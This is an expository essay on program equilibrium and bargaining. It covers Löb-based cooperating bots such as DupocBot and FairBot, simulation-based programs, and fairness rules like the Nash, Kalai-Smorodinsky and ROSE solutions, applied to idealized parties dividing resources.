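Yet for large k, two copies of CupodBot both defect. The argument is the same as for DupocBot with the actions swapped. Let D be the statement "both programs defect". If there is a short enough proof of D, both programs find it and defect, so the axioms prove □D → D. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then gives a proof of D. This requires no hostile intention, since each program defects because it has correctly proved that the other will.

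The outcome therefore depends on which statement a program tries to prove, because searching for a proof of either cooperation or defection makes that action self-fulfilling. CupodBot looks kinder because it cooperates by default, but it never reaches that default when it meets its copy.

Critch and colleagues conclude that two organizations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and that both could end up defecting if they then open their books. The organizations would do better to adopt a policy like DupocBot's before becoming transparent. The same applies to people who can inspect one another through an extrapolation process. Someone who assumes the best about others unless she has proof to the contrary rarely has that proof in ordinary life, but she might under mutual inspection.

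Conditional statements can go wrong in subtler ways. Critch and colleagues describe a program, CIMCIC, that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will". They show that it is unexploitable and cooperates both with its copy and with DupocBot. Another program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you'll defect". Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had thought it would cooperate.

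In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If DIMCID finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you'll defect", it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true, whatever the opponent does. Because finding a proof would make the statement true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists, so DIMCID always defects. CIMCIC doesn't have this problem because finding its proof makes it cooperate, and then the statement is true only if the opponent cooperates too.

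### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The obvious argument, by symmetry, isn't enough. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, but it doesn't change the part of the program that checks proofs. As far as anyone knew, statements about defection might have had shorter proofs than statements about cooperation.

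Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by designing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols for the actions to Peano Arithmetic, along with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

Swapping cooperation and defection in both DupocBot and CupodBot turns each program into the other. The swap also reverses the action each program plays, so the two must play opposite actions against each other. Exactly one of them therefore cooperates, and it can't be DupocBot, which is unexploitable. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k, though the proof is specific to this proof system.

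With the earlier payoffs and a large k, the results are:

| | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot gets | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot gets | 0 | 1 |

Whichever of the two you face, you get two more points by being DupocBot.

### What the computer checked

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalized theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Theirs is the first such treatment of programs with limited proof searches, and it runs to about 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of it over about two months, from definitions and statements that the human authors designed.

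More than half of those lines replace an assumption in the earlier work. Löb's theorem for limited searches requires the proof system to verify its own proofs without using too many symbols. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the number of symbols grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough. Their proof that two copies of DupocBot cooperate still doesn't give the value of k at which cooperation starts.

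Of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, counting each program with its own copy, 69 have been settled. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about how long a proof that a search has failed must be. You can discover that a statement has no proof of up to k characters by checking every string up to that length, but a proof of this fact may be longer than k characters.

This creates a problem for PrudentBot. To cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. The original PrudentBot used stronger axioms for this, but these no longer guarantee a short enough proof if both searches have the same limit. A PrudentBot with one limit for both tests either cooperates with both its copy and DupocBot or defects against both, depending on the answer to the open question. Barasz and colleagues expected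 their results to carry over to limited searches with suitable settings, which is now certain for FairBot but not for this version of PrudentBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. They started with eight programs, including DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, in 1,000 different random mixtures. All 1,000 populations ended up cooperating fully, and DupocBot survived in every one, even though universal defection was also an equilibrium. With two more programs, 97.5% of populations ended up cooperating. This is some evidence that cooperation is the easier equilibrium to reach, but it comes from programs that had many generations to adapt. An extrapolation process that runs only once would give idealized parties no such chance. (The same work includes experiments in which programs see only part of each other.)

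### Running the other program

A program can also predict what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and copies the resulting action.

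Suppose Alice and Bob both use this program. Alice's program stops at once with probability ε. Otherwise it runs Bob's, which stops with probability ε or runs Alice's again, and so on. The chance that the process ends at exactly the nth run is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over every possible n gives

ε · [1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …] = ε · (1/ε) = 1,

so the process finishes with probability 1. On average it takes 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.01, that is 100 runs, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

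The last run always cooperates, since that is the only way to stop. Every earlier run copies the one after it, so the first run cooperates too. Both parties therefore cooperate with probability 1, although each program cooperates unprompted only 1% of the time.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the simulated runs take the place of earlier rounds. He uses the same method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game.

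Against the simulating program, DefectBot, which always defects, gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. With these payoffs, that is more than the 2 it could get by cooperating only if ε is more than one half. The simulating program is still exploitable. When ε is 0.01, DefectBot averages 1.02 against it, and the simulating program averages 0.99, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting.

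### Parties who choose different programs

One idealized person might rely on proofs and another on simulation, and the two can still cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) found that any two of DupocBot, CIMCIC, a modified PrudentBot and his own simulating program cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of these four.

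Suppose Alice uses DupocBot and Bob uses the simulating program. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, Alice's cooperates. If Alice's program cooperates, so does Bob's, because it either cooperates outright or copies hers. So if there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The original PrudentBot would defect against the simulating program because that program sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. The modified version requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the simulating program if θ is below 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, it cooperates when θ is 0.95 but not when θ is 0.995.

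Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, so his results for PrudentBot leave the same question open. The other three programs don't rely on proving that a search failed. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma, idealized parties wouldn't have to agree on a common text beforehand if each picked one of these policies. But in the division game, a program that looks for proof of cooperation would first need a definition of which splits count as cooperating.

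## The case that bargaining only moves to the choice of programs

A program can search for proof that the other party is cooperating only after someone has defined cooperation. In the division game, that definition is exactly what the parties dispute. Sceptics conclude that mutual inspection leaves the bargaining unsettled, because the parties now argue over which programs to submit instead of how to divide the continent.

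Vladimir Slepnev made this argument most clearly in 2010, on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as cousin_it. He had just worked out how to replace copy-matching with Löb's theorem, so he was objecting to other people's hopes for his own result.

### Slepnev's argument

*AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev, 2010) begins with a puzzle about a program that searches through every proof up to some enormous length. The program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will return 1, and 0 otherwise. Slepnev concludes from Löb's theorem that it returns 1. In a second puzzle, two programs each return 1 if they can prove that both return the same value. Both again return 1, even if their authors wrote them independently. If 1 means "cooperate", the two programs cooperate without having to be copies of each other.

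But the first puzzle doesn't depend on the number 1, since the program returns 9 if you write 9 instead. Two copies of CupodBot defect for the same reason. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says that a program therefore has to look for proof of the good action. Löb's theorem gets the parties to the outcome that their programs try to prove, and the programmers still have to choose that outcome.

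The argument about fairness took place in the comments on another of Slepnev's posts, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The post describes a program that searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, the result is worth 1,000", then takes the action with the highest proven value. A reader asked what would happen if two of these programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Slepnev didn't believe the reasoning carried over to games with several players. If you made the payoffs slightly unequal, he wrote, the programs would be "back to square one".

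Part of his reason was that Alice's program can't prove it will cooperate until it rules out finding a proof that defecting gives a higher payoff. Ruling this out amounts to assuming that its own axioms are consistent, which it can't prove.

He also argued more generally that a program that plays every game as well as possible, including against its own copy, is extremely unlikely to exist. You could resolve any conflict by having such a program play both sides, so it would contain a formula for the one correct compromise in every dispute. Judging from the literature on bargaining, Slepnev thought there was almost certainly no such formula. He made an exception for conflicts in which the parties can freely transfer payoffs to each other, as with money. For those, he was satisfied with the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint gains according to what each party contributes.

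For games with two actions per party, one commenter proposed a program that plays the safer action unless it can prove that the other gives a higher payoff. Slepnev was impressed once he saw that the program would defect against an opponent that always cooperates, but he asked how to handle more than two actions. The obvious extension is to assume some accepted method of finding a fair combination of actions, use Löb's theorem to reach it, and punish the other party if that fails. Tennenholtz's folk theorem program does much the same by comparing program texts, and it also needs someone to supply the target combination.

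In Slepnev's view, fairness and enforcement are separate problems. Replacing copy-matching with Löb's theorem gives the parties a better way to enforce a deal, because their programs no longer need identical text. It doesn't help them find a deal, and he was frustrated that people kept expecting it to.

### Which statement to prove

The commenter objected that his program had no built-in notion of fairness and was written only to maximize its own payoff. Slepnev asked which single statement the program would try to prove. Mutual cooperation is the obvious candidate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the division game the program has to aim for one of eleven efficient splits.

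The commenter agreed, but still hoped that a program could work through the options in some order. But the parties would disagree about the order too. Alice would like to start with the split that gives her the most and work down, which is the reverse of Bob's order. There is also a technical difficulty, which PrudentBot shares. A program moves on to its second option only after failing to prove the first, and the other program may not be able to prove that this search failed.

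He also tried a narrower claim. In symmetric games, where the parties are in the same position, the right answer seems to be the best outcome in which everyone acts alike. This needs no theory of bargaining. Slepnev answered with the division game. Two copies of a program that followed this rule would each name 5. But the program was also supposed to do as well as it could against an opponent that ignores it. If Bob replaces his copy with a program that always names 9, Alice's program names 1, since 1 is better than nothing. Bob gets 9 instead of 5, so the two copies weren't in equilibrium. (Whether Alice's program ought to yield to a fixed demand of 9 is a dispute of its own, and programs with their own standard of fairness would refuse.)

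The symmetry of the game suggests an even split even without programs, but you still have to persuade both parties to submit programs designed to reach it.

### The division game with proofs

The worked example in this part is new and does not come from the literature. It adapts FairBot's policy to the division game. For each whole number s from 1 to 9, program s does the following:

- It searches for a proof that the other party takes 10 − s.
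- If it finds one, it takes s.
- Otherwise it demands 10.

Demanding 10 is the punishment, because it leaves the other party with nothing whatever number that party names.

Suppose Alice submits program s and Bob submits program 10 − s. If s is 6, both are aiming for a split of six for Alice and four for Bob. The proof that they succeed is the same as for two FairBots, except that "Alice takes s" and "Bob takes 10 − s" replace the two statements about cooperating. If there were a proof of both statements, each program would take its intended share and both statements would be true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Alice therefore takes s and Bob takes 10 − s, for a total of exactly 10.

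To see whether this is an equilibrium, keep Alice's program fixed and let Bob consider every alternative. If his new program provably takes 10 − s, he gets what he had before. If it takes any other number, Alice's program can't find the proof it needs, because the axioms prove only true statements. It then demands 10, and Bob gets nothing. The same happens if he takes 10 − s but his code is too complicated for anyone to prove it. So Bob can't gain by switching, and neither can Alice, by the same reasoning. This works for every s from 1 to 9. An agreement that gives Alice nine tenths of the continent is as stable as one that divides it equally. (The splits 10/0 and 0/10 can be stable too, but you can't threaten someone with nothing when nothing is what they already get.)

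Now suppose Alice and Bob both submit program 6. Each copy searches for a proof that the other takes 4, but program 6 only takes 6 or demands 10, so there is no such proof. Both copies therefore demand 10, and Alice and Bob get nothing.

| Alice's program | Bob's program | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

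In the last row, the parties fail to agree even though each wants only 4, because each program requires the other to take exactly 6. Of the 81 ways to pair the nine programs, only the nine in which the numbers total 10 succeed.

You can fix this with a more lenient program, which takes s if it can prove that the other party takes at most 10 − s. Löb's theorem applies as before whenever the two numbers total 10 or less, so 45 of the 81 pairs now succeed. In the other 36, the parties ask for more than 10 in total and both get nothing.

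With the lenient programs, though, each party gets the number in its own program if the two numbers total at most 10, and both get nothing if they total more. Those are the rules of the division game, so choosing among these programs is the same problem as choosing a number, and the parties are no closer to solving it.

People can also use their choice of programs to change who wins a contest without bargaining. Filan took part in an online Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each person could submit up to three programs and people could bet on which program would win. He realized afterwards that he should have written two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's, and then bet on the third.

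### What follows from the folk theorem

The sceptical position is that many outcomes are stable, that the theory doesn't select a fair one, and that the parties may choose programs that clash. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

The folk theorem shows that many outcomes are stable. In the division game, the security level is 0, so the theorem allows every split. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has lopsided equilibria when the parties can randomize. In Oesterheld's example, one party always cooperates and gets an average payoff of 1.2, while the other cooperates 60% of the time and gets 2.4.

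The definition of a program equilibrium doesn't pick out a fair outcome, because a 9/1 split satisfies it as well as a 5/5 split does. *Supergames*, a textbook chapter on repeated games, makes the same complaint about the equilibria in the original folk theorem, saying that the theorem provides "no guidance on which ones will be played". Researchers do look for good equilibria, and Oesterheld told Filan that this is more or less the point of the subject, but their preference for good equilibria isn't part of the definition.

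Another theory might still pick a single outcome. Another reader on LessWrong pointed Slepnev to a 1953 paper in which the mathematician John Nash gives a unique solution for conflicts between two parties. Under Nash's rule, the solution in a simple case like the division game is the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. That product is 25 for a 5/5 split, 24 for a 6/4 split and 9 for a 9/1 split. Slepnev tried and failed to get the same answer from programs that maximize their own payoffs. A program can be written to follow Nash's rule, but a party who would do better under another rule needs a reason to submit that program.

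Parties who aren't in the same position usually have several rules to choose from. Suppose we can compare Alice's and Bob's benefits, and each tenth of the continent is worth four times as much to Alice as to Bob. Dividing the land equally gives each of them 5 tenths, which is also the split under Nash's rule. Equalizing their benefits gives Alice 2 tenths and Bob 8. Maximizing the total benefit gives Alice everything. Each of these divisions has some claim to be fair, and a program can enforce any of them.

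Slepnev himself suspected that some games have no answer because their descriptions leave out whatever would decide the matter in real life. He mentions the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which two parties take turns making offers and each loses something by waiting. If Alice's share loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, Bob's loses 20%, and Alice makes the first offer, then she gets

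(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.28,

or about 71%. If you forget to include their impatience, the split looks arbitrary. This offers some hope of an answer, though not necessarily a fair one, since Alice does better only because she can afford to wait. In a simulation, the designers of the extrapolation process might also decide how much delay costs and who speaks first, and they would then be influencing the split without meaning to.

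The folk theorem is only about equilibria, so the claim that parties may clash doesn't follow from it. Two copies of program 6 aren't in equilibrium, since either party could get 4 by switching to program 4. The theorem allows equilibria in which bargaining fails, such as two programs that always demand 10. But to predict that parties will submit incompatible programs, you have to assume something about how they choose, for example that they choose at the same time, without a shared custom to guide them, and that each thinks the other might give way.

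How often they clash depends on these assumptions. Suppose both parties use the lenient programs and are deciding only between 4 and 6. A party that asks for 4 always gets it, while a party that asks for 6 gets it unless the other asks for 6 too. The two choices are equally good if the other party asks for 6 a third of the time, because 6 × 2/3 = 4. If both randomize like this, they clash in one case out of nine. If they are deciding between 1 and 9 instead, each asks for 9 eight times out of nine, and they clash in 64 cases out of 81, or 79%.

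Those figures apply only if the parties can't submit cleverer programs. A program could read the number in the other party's program and take whatever is left. That would avoid the clash, but it would also reward anyone who submitted program 9.

You might think that the parties could simply talk first. Oesterheld mentions this as a way to make copy-matching work: one party announces the program it intends to submit and asks the other to submit the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is a helpful suggestion. In the division game, "I'm submitting program 6, so please submit program 4" is an opening offer, and Bob may have an announcement of his own. (If one of them can make the announcement binding before the other speaks, they are in a commitment race.)

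### When there is nothing left to bargain over

The best reply to Slepnev is that some conflicts are only problems of enforcement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where nobody can randomize, mutual cooperation is the only deal available, so the parties have nothing to bargain about. Conditional programs raise each party's payoff from 1 to 2 without creating a dispute over shares in the choice of programs.

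Slepnev's own distinction supports this reply. If enforcement and fairness are separate problems, solving enforcement is progress even if fairness remains unsolved. Kalai and colleagues compare conditional commitments to legal contracts, in which each side promises to honour the contract on condition that the other does. Contract law doesn't set the price of a house, so the buyer and seller still have to haggle, but the sale would be much harder if neither could rely on the other to keep the agreement.

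Both parties can gain from a deal even if it is lopsided. In Oesterheld's example, the party who always cooperates gets 1.2, which is unfair but more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If both parties insist on being the one who cooperates only 60% of the time, their programs both defect. They miss the gains from a deal, but each gets 1, as they would have without programs.

In the division game, agreements never needed enforcing, so the players gain nothing from programs that can enforce them. If Alice and Bob would have split the continent equally out of habit, but the chance to write programs tempts each to try for 6, mutual inspection has made them worse off.

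An enforceable deal can also fall through because of bargaining. Suppose Alice offers Bob the deal worth 1.2 to him. He gains by accepting, but if he is known to accept any improvement, Alice has no reason to offer more. So he may hold out for 2, and while he does, both of them get 1. There is more reason to hold out when more of the gain is negotiable.

A gain for the parties isn't always a gain for everyone else. When shops promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become each shop's best choice, whatever the others do. Kalai and colleagues use this as an example of conditional commitment making an arrangement more efficient, but it is efficient only for the sellers, since their customers pay higher prices.

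### How many disagreements are only about enforcement

Slepnev's objection would be correct but wouldn't matter much if most conflicts among idealized people were pure enforcement problems. In his post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in two stages that such problems are rare.

In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If you expect the other hunter to go for the stag, you want to go too, so cooperation is stable once both expect it. Demski argues that most apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas are like this, because people meet repeatedly, have reputations, sign contracts, or know a lot about how the others think. Reading each other's source code is his extreme case of knowing how others think.

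But a stag hunt usually has several stags, and people want different ones. Demski illustrates this with two friends choosing between two pubs. If they meet at Alice's favourite, she gets 20 and Bob gets 10. If they meet at Bob's, the payoffs are reversed. If each goes alone to their own favourite, they get 2 each. Neither friend wants to cheat, and both would much rather meet at the other's favourite than spend the evening apart, but they still have to agree on a pub. He concludes that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems", and that they get harder as more people take part.

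A reader tested this on five supposed Prisoner's Dilemmas from Wikipedia's list: climate negotiations, relationships, marketing, doping in sport and the nuclear arms race. The pub game fitted climate, relationships and the arms race very well. In doping, it fitted the negotiation over the rules and who would enforce them, but not an athlete's choice to dope. Marketing remained a Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because rival companies face limits on what they may say to each other. The reader counted four out of five in Demski's favour. This is one person's judgement of a few cases, and many conflicts would look like bargaining if you counted setting up the enforcement as part of them. The marketing exception is still interesting, because parties who can read each other's policies would have no such trouble communicating.

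Nobody has measured what share of idealized people's disagreements would be pure enforcement problems. Some do look like it. For example, nearly everyone might prefer that nobody exaggerates their wishes, or that people don't use up their influence blocking one another. But a disagreement over whether a continent should have cities on it is plainly not an enforcement problem. Learning more wouldn't obviously help, since the two sides might agree on every fact about wilderness and still want different things.

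Enforcement is also less necessary in an extrapolation process than in ordinary life. Countries that sign a climate treaty keep running their own power stations, so each can break the treaty later. Idealized people couldn't go back on their compromise once they had settled on who gets what, because the AI would carry it out for them. Conditional programs could still keep people honest while the process was working out the compromise, but the AI's power to carry it out wouldn't determine how much of the continent to leave wild.

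## The case that programs can carry their own standard of fairness

The definition of a program equilibrium allows a 9/1 split of the continent, but Alice can still reason about which program it would be wise to submit. If her program makes greedy demands unprofitable, anyone who can predict it has a reason not to make them. On this view, people who reason well about their choice of program would move away from lopsided splits.

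### A demand for nine

Slepnev objected to programs that take the remaining 1 when Bob's program always names 9, because two copies of such a program aren't in equilibrium. The commenter who had been arguing with him agreed that this would matter in a tournament, but was less sure that it would matter for an agent reasoning about the whole world. He compared Bob's program to a rock that Alice finds with a demand for 9 written on it. If she always takes the remaining 1, others have a reason to leave such rocks where she will find them. He suggested that Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, might do this.

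But the commenter thought it mattered why the rock was there. If Clippy left it after working out that Alice would give in, then a policy of refusing would have stopped Clippy from leaving it. If Clippy would have left it anyway, she loses 1 by refusing and changes nothing. He couldn't make this argument precise, and he was especially unsure about the second half.

Alice may not know which case she is in. Suppose a fraction r of the people who would demand 9 from someone who gives in have predicted her policy, and would ask for 5 if she were going to refuse. Refusing gets her 5r on average and giving in gets her 1, so she should refuse if r is more than one fifth. Idealized parties would presumably predict each other well, which favours refusing.

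### Refusing by degrees

A program that refuses outright loses the gains from cooperation even when the other party sincerely has a different idea of what is fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a more gradual policy.

Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times. In each round, the parties get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout 8 each. Suppose the other party has read your code and offers to cooperate in three rounds if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and they would get 14. That's better for you than the 8 you'd get if you both always defected, but if you accept, everyone who reads your code will offer you the same deal. Yudkowsky thinks you should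 obviously refuse.

But the other party might sincerely believe that 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. Accepting this would reward people for holding convenient beliefs. You could instead accept 10 for you and 11 for them. They would get less than the 12 they would have had by agreeing with you, and you would get less than the 11 they thought you were due, so neither of you would profit from the disagreement. You would both still do better than 8. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other party also does worse than they would under a fair one.

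You can do the same with a lottery. Suppose Alice thinks 5 is fair and Bob's program names 6. Her program names 4 with probability p, and Bob gets his 6. Otherwise it names 5, which brings the total to 11, and both get nothing. Bob averages 6p, so he would have done better by asking for 5 if

6p < 5, or p < 5/6.

If p is 0.8, Bob averages 4.8 and Alice averages 3.2. She could have had 4 by giving in, so she pays 0.8 to make asking for 6 a mistake. Larger demands need a lower chance of acceptance:

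| Bob demands | Alice accepts with probability just under | Bob averages just under | Alice averages just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The last row is a compromise in the dispute over the rock. Alice takes the 1 often enough to get something from a demand that would have been made anyway, but not often enough to make 9 a good demand. She now does better than by always giving in if r is more than a tenth, whereas before r had to be more than a fifth.

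Accepting with probability just under 5/6 is too generous if Bob might also meet people who always give in. If a tenth of the people he meets always accept 4, the others have to keep his expected payoff below 4.89 to make asking for 6 unprofitable on average, so they should accept no more than about 81% of the time.

Alice also has to consider Bob's other opportunities. Yudkowsky gives the example of selling someone half as many paperclips because they insist on an unfairly low price. This doesn't deter the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. Bob might likewise make up his losses by dealing with other idealized parties.

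### When both think six is fair

Now suppose Alice and Bob each think they are due 6 and the other is due 4. If Bob demands 6, Alice accepts with a probability just under 4/6, so that he averages just under the 4 she thinks he is due. She then averages just under 2.67.

They can do better if both name 4. Neither then gets more than the other thinks fair, and two tenths of the continent go unused. Each party gets 1 less than under an even split and 2 less than it feels entitled to, but if both insisted on 6, they would get nothing.

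A reader of Yudkowsky's post called Stuart proposed this as a general rule, in which each party gets what the other considers its fair share. If Alice claims a, Bob claims b, and the two claims total more than 10, then

Alice gets 10 − b and Bob gets 10 − a.

They waste a + b − 10, the amount by which they overclaimed. A share of 4 each is no more than they would average by gambling between demands of 4 and 6. But when people gamble, each gains by convincing the other to expect a demand of 6, whereas under Stuart's rule a person's claim has no effect on their own share.

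The drawback is that you also have no reason to keep your claim modest. Another reader imagined "pirates", who want as much as possible for themselves and, when two options are equally good for them, pick the one that is worse for you. A pirate would claim all 10 and leave you with nothing. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by giving the demander slightly less with each step away from fairness, and even a tiny loss is enough to deter a pirate.

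These policies would enforce any standard that the parties share. If both think Alice is due 7, Bob gets 3 and can only lose by asking for more. Yudkowsky hopes that people would settle on a "Galactic Schelling Point", a standard that everyone expects everyone else to use because it stands out. An even split stands out in the division game because the parties are in the same position. When their positions differ, you need a theory of fairness, which Yudkowsky's post deliberately takes as given.

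### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) compares several such theories using an imaginary negotiation. A country that wants to join the European Union must agree with the EU on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on EU goods. The EU's payoff is 1 − t. The country's is √t, so it gains less from each further increase in the tariff. If they don't agree, both get 0.

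As before, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs from disagreement. Here the product is (1 − t)√t, which is largest when t is 1/3. The EU gets 0.67 and the country gets 0.58.

Nash proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. It is efficient, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. The agreement it selects doesn't depend on the units used for each party's payoffs, and stays the same if some of the other possible agreements become unavailable.

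Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the last property. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of what it could hope to gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

(x₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the best payoffs each could get without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. In the tariff negotiation, each could hope for 1, so they get equal payoffs. That happens at a tariff of 0.38, where both get 0.62. In place of the property they rejected, Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a guarantee that new opportunities never hurt you if they leave the other party's best hope unchanged.

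Under both rules, you can gain by making disagreement worse for the other party. Suppose the parties in the division game can name fractions, and Alice finds a way to make Bob lose 6 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution changes from 5 each to 8 for Alice and 2 for Bob. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 6.2 and Bob about 3.8.

### The ROSE value

In 2022 a LessWrong writer proposed the ROSE value, which is designed so that people don't profit from inventing ways to hurt each other. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties who can pay each other, the definition works like this:

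1. Suppose Alice goes first. She chooses an action, expecting Bob to respond with whatever is best for him. She pays him just enough to do what is best for the two of them combined instead. Let E₁ be the most she can end up with in this way.
2. Bob then offers her E₁ to join him in whichever pair of actions has the highest total payoff, M. He keeps the remaining M − E₁.
3. If Bob goes first, the roles are reversed, so he gets E₂ and Alice gets M − E₂.
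4. The ROSE value is each party's average over the two orders. Alice gets (M + E₁ − E₂)/2 and Bob gets (M + E₂ − E₁)/2.

Suppose only Bob has a choice to make. His favourite option is worth 41 to him and 10 to Alice, while another is worth 30 to him and 50 to her. The second has the higher total, 80, so Alice pays him 11 to choose it. He ends up with 41 and she with 39, whoever goes first.

If Bob gains a button that destroys 100 of Alice's payoff without affecting his own, the ROSE value stays the same, because the button doesn't increase the total payoff or what Bob could get by choosing what is best for himself. An older rule, the CoCo value, starts from the outcome in which each party tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, then splits the gain from cooperating equally. Under that rule, the button raises Bob's payoff from 55.5 to 105.5 and lowers Alice's from 24.5 to −25.5.

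If the parties can't pay each other, the definition uses an imaginary currency. Near any efficient agreement, the amount one party has to give up for the other to gain a little sets an exchange rate between their payoffs. At that rate, the parties' gains over disagreement are equal at the Nash solution, while at a ROSE solution their concessions are equal, where a concession is the gap between a party's best hope and what it gets.

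In the tariff negotiation, the EU concedes t and the country concedes 1 − √t. A small gain for the country costs the EU 2√t times as much, so the ROSE solution satisfies

t = 2√t(1 − √t),

which gives a tariff of 4/9.

| Rule | Tariff | EU gets | Country gets | Alice's share of 10 if failure costs Bob 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
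| ROSE | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 5 |

Alice's threat doesn't change the ROSE solution because each party could still hope for 10. But if Alice had a good alternative that gave her 4 without Bob, he couldn't hope for more than 6, and all three rules would give her 7.

A rule can resist threats and still be unfair. One reader imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value she pays him a cent, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. The reader's solution was for the baker to agree on a price before baking.

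Some threats also still work. Bob's button hurts Alice equally whatever she does, but he could instead spoil all of her options except the one he wants her to take. The inventor of the ROSE value acknowledged that this kind of threat benefits Bob, although his gain depends on how much he wants her to comply, and making the harm worse doesn't increase it.

A conflict can also have several ROSE solutions. The inventor suggested bargaining again over which one to use, since each round should leave less to argue about. A reader replied that one stubborn party could still threaten to wreck everything over the last small disagreement.

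### Bargaining over rules instead of shares

In the tariff negotiation, the EU wants to use the Nash solution and the country prefers ROSE. Economists call the problem of settling such disputes "meta-bargaining". In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) credit the economist Eric van Damme with being the first to model parties who have different notions of fairness.

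Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, studied a game in which two parties choose bargaining rules instead of demands. If you imagine a referee carrying out the procedure, it goes as follows:

1. Each party chooses a rule without knowing the other's choice. The rule has to be efficient, treat identical parties identically and not depend on the units of payoff. It also can't give a party less because the other has become more averse to risk.
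2. The referee applies both rules to the available outcomes. If they select the same outcome, that is the result.
3. If the rules conflict, each party's payoff under its own rule becomes the most it can get. The referee removes every outcome that gives either party more than this.
4. The referee applies both rules to the outcomes that are left and repeats the process. The result is the outcome that this process approaches.

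Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every conflict of this kind. If the other party chooses the Nash solution, you can't gain by choosing a different one.

You can see why if the EU chooses Nash's rule and the country chooses Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The EU claims 0.667 and the country claims 0.618, but no tariff can give them both that much. After the referee removes the excessive outcomes, the EU's claim stays the same, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on outcomes that nobody chose. The country's claim depends on each side's best hope, and the country's has fallen further than the EU's, so its claim drops to 0.597. It drops to 0.587 after another round and keeps falling towards 0.577, the country's payoff under Nash's rule.

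The country therefore gains nothing by choosing differently. If both had chosen the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the EU could have raised its payoff from 0.618 to 0.667 by switching to Nash's rule.

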